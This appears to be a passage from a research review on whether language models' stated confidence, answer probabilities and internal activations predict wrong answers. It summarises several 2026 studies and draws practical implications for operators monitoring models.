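With more than two options, this rescaling can change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer 60% on one question and splits the rest equally among three other options. On another question, it gives its chosen answer 55%, one alternative 44.8% and the other two 0.1% each. With τ = 4, the 60% becomes 33% and the 55% becomes 42%, reversing their order. Rescaling answer probabilities can therefore change AUROC, while rescaling a single stated rating can't.

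The second signal comes from activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Researchers record them at a chosen token for many answers marked right or wrong, then fit a logistic regression, called a linear probe, that uses them to predict whether an answer is right. If the probe predicts correctness on new answers, the activations contain information about correctness, although the model may not use it. Part of any advantage the probe has over an ordinary rating may come from its training on marked answers, which the rating did not have.

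### Probabilities and ratings on factual questions

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Each model answered with a single digit. In a separate call, it received the question and its own answer and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table gives the AUROC of both measures for telling right answers from wrong ones.

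| | Stated confidence | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The probabilities score 10 to 20 points higher than the stated ratings for every model. The size of this lead is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's probabilities on the questions used to choose τ. That is 15 points above the table's figure, and the gap is too large to be due to chance with 1,000 questions in each set. The higher figure may cover all four answer options instead of only the chosen one.

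The researchers probed only one of the four models, Gemma, and found that its activations held no more information about correctness than its probabilities did. A probe at the last token before the answer reached 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues describe both measures of confidence as partial readings of a richer internal state, because the activations predicted each measure well beyond what the other measure could. But the probe gives no sign that this extra information helps predict whether the answer is right.

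The gap was much wider for a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, on open trivia questions. Its stated confidence was near 100% for almost every answer, and Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that it had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of the model's first answer token, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, had an AUROC of 0.701. Probes reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

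These internal signals may predict failure largely because they reflect the question rather than the particular attempt. When Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 similar questions, the model got 48% of the questions right every time and 36% wrong every time. Most questions therefore leave little to detect about a particular attempt. A probe can score well by recognising which questions the model fails, just as an effort rating can score well by following difficulty.

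### Degraded photographs

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested models that answer questions about images. Qwen2-VL, with two billion parameters, identified the dish in 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with the photographs degraded in six ways, such as blur and poor light, at three levels each. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including the clean photographs. The internal signal was the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer.

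| | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The result for clean photographs depends on a single error, whose token probability was lower than that of about 92% of the correct answers. Ferdous calls the difference between the two signals robust in this condition because their confidence intervals do not overlap. But the intervals come from resampling the same answers, and resampling one error can't show how a second one would have scored. The conditions with 7 to 13 errors provide stronger evidence, and in them the internal signal clearly performs better.

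Average token probability gave an operator little warning in severe low light, where the model did no better than guessing. It fell by only 0.057 from its level on clean photographs. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC, but the difference was well within chance. Token probabilities did less well in a second small model, SmolVLM, where their AUROC was 0.77 on clean photographs and 0.54 in severe low light. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the image before it reaches the model.

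### Models that reason before answering

Answer probabilities lose most of their advantage over stated ratings once a model reasons at length. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compares the two measures for Gemini 3 Flash and for Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on, using questions from a factual quiz, two hard exam collections (MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam.

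| | Stated confidence | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, factual quiz | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini, SuperGPQA | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, factual quiz | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Stated confidence is ahead in four of the seven comparisons and averages 0.64, against 0.60 for the probabilities. By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually settled on an option, so the probability of that option's label is close to 100% whether or not it is right. On the quiz and MMLU-Pro, the model therefore had to give its current answer after its reasoning was cut off at 95% of its length. On SuperGPQA, the same cutoff gave Gemini an AUROC of only about 0.52, so the paper uses the probability after the full reasoning there.

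The result therefore depends on where one reads the probability, and the paper treats that probability as only a partial measure of a reasoning model's uncertainty. The rating also had an advantage because its prompt included the full reasoning. Even so, operators of reasoning models have no clear reason to prefer answer probabilities to a stated rating.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

The same paper offers an explanation for why a rating can be worse than the model's own probabilities at finding errors. After the model had answered and rated its confidence, a further prompt showed it the answer again and asked it to choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The paper measures the difference as

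gap = AUROC for the choice − AUROC for correctness

The gap for stated confidence averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The gap for answer probabilities in models without reasoning averaged 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that a confidence rating mainly reflects how likely the model is to stick to its answer.

A gap alone can't establish this, because a model that withholds every answer rated below some cut-off makes its choice predictable from the rating, even if the rating is poor at identifying errors. The paper therefore used a linear regression to predict the rating from the answer probability and kept only the residual, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. In the models without reasoning, the residual still predicted whether the model withheld its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC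 for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In several cases, answers with lower residuals were more often correct. If the residual were simply further evidence about correctness, it should have predicted both.

A mistaken belief would produce the same pattern, however. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a certain scientist won a prize. It rates that answer highly and later stands by it because it sincerely but wrongly estimates that the answer is right. Such errors would link the rating to the choice but not to correctness. The prompts may strengthen the link too, since the model sees its earlier answer both when it rates and when it chooses. Operators face the same problem under either explanation, because a high rating predicts that the model will stand by an answer more reliably than it predicts that the answer is right.

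Activations in Gemma 4 31B also predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. A probe at the token just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before any prompt had mentioned withholding answers. A probe for correctness at the same token reached 0.66, about the same as the model's stated confidence and answer probabilities combined.

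Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues took the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new ones. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it. Some of this effect is to be expected, because they had sorted the questions partly by the probability the model gave to abstaining. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was only slightly higher at the higher abstention rate (59.2%, compared with 53.7%), so the signal strongly affected whether the model abstained but was only weakly related to whether its answers were wrong.

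### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

A monitor might detect that something has gone wrong in a long task but fail to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested these two abilities separately with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In some conversations, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's earlier answers with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They tested four models with three to eight billion parameters, one of them both with and without reasoning.

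A linear probe distinguished altered conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and above 0.91 for kinds of error missing from its training data. But when the researchers used the probe's output to predict which altered conversations would end in failure, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. Stated confidence did not predict failure either, since the ratings fell at the two ends of the scale and the error rate was about the same at both.

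Despite this contrast, the activations may still contain information about failure. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect planted errors, then tested how well its output predicted failure. A probe trained on final outcomes might have done better. They also defined failure narrowly, counting only problems that the model solves without the planted error and gets wrong with it. Problems that the model gets wrong both ways therefore belong to the comparison group. The models without reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most answers in that group must have been wrong as well. The AUROC near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence about whether the probe could separate right final answers from wrong ones.

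Planted errors may also be easier to detect than errors the model makes itself. A total that is ten times too large contradicts the numbers before it, but a model that misunderstands a problem may produce steps that are consistent with each other.

Detected errors were still hard to repair. Having the model redo the altered step reduced the share of conversations in which the probe raised an alarm from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, with no matching gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues did better by sampling several continuations and keeping the one whose activations looked least like an error. On the larger Llama model, this corrected four answers without making any correct ones wrong, but that is too few corrections to base a monitoring system on.

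### What stated confidence adds to a reasoning trace

Operators who can't see activations may still be able to see the model's written reasoning. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) turns that text into a confidence score. The model reasons about an exam question four times without seeing the answer options. An embedding model then converts overlapping 30-word windows of each trace into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The score depends on how close each trace's second-to-last window is to each possible answer.

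For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medical and science questions, this score alone separated right picks from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.82. However, the pick is the option nearest to the trace, which may not be the answer the model would have given.

The researchers chose the second-to-last window in advance because the last one often just states the answer. On GPQA, the hard science questions, options closer to the last window were less likely to be correct. They attribute this to the text having moved by then towards whichever answer the model is about to give. This fits the idea that a model's closing statements follow its commitment to an answer.

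They then tested whether stated confidence adds information beyond the closeness score and a judging model's estimate of whether the right answer is among the candidates. That estimate mainly reflects how hard the question is. The judge's estimate added information beyond the other two measures in all 18 combinations of question set and models, the closeness score did so in 16, and stated confidence did so in only six. Stated confidence takes much less computation, though, because the full method needs several traces and calls to other models.

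### Training a model to state what it holds

If a model contains information that its stated rating leaves out, training might teach the model to include it. Cacioli tested this in a preregistered study of Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer to each question, followed by that confidence figure.

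The registered version failed. It used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had a confidence target near 95%, and the model learned to state high confidence every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. Training with the confidence figures shuffled among the questions gave 0.501, so the improvement came from the figures and not from practice with the format. Out of 1,000 answers, the model trained on the unshuffled figures stated 5% confidence for 494, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498, of which 77% were right. On MMLU exam questions, which the training had not covered, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

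The method counts correct answers, which requires an answer key, so the model learned from graded questions, as a probe does. The title calls the method distilling self-consistency, although self-consistency means agreement between repeated answers.

Accuracy fell to 49.7% in this version, which matters to an operator who could instead use an internal signal on the original model. If an expert checks the 494 answers rated 5%, about 114 errors remain among the answers rated 95%. On the original model, checking the 494 answers with the highest entropy would leave about 145 errors, and using the probe Cacioli treats as primary, which has an AUROC of 0.805, would leave about 105. Both estimates assume that the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. The trained rating thus conveys much of the information the probe detects, in text any user can read. But this result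 comes from one unplanned experiment on one small model.

In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) leave the model unchanged and train a small added network that uses the model's internal states to predict whether the model's answer is right. The model loses no accuracy, but the added network makes the prediction, so the result does not show that the model can state its own uncertainty.

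### A test for effort and ability

The same comparison would be easy to run for effort and ability on an open model. Researchers could collect all three ratings along with the answer probabilities and activations, then test whether effort still helps predict failure in a regression that already includes an internal signal. If it doesn't, an operator with access to that signal doesn't need to ask the model about effort.

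The commitment account suggests a second test, which is to compare how well effort ratings predict correctness with how well they predict the model's choice to give or withhold its answer. If effort depends less than confidence on the model's readiness to stand by its answer, it should predict both about equally well. A gap as large as the 0.16 for confidence would mean that asking about effort doesn't avoid the problem.
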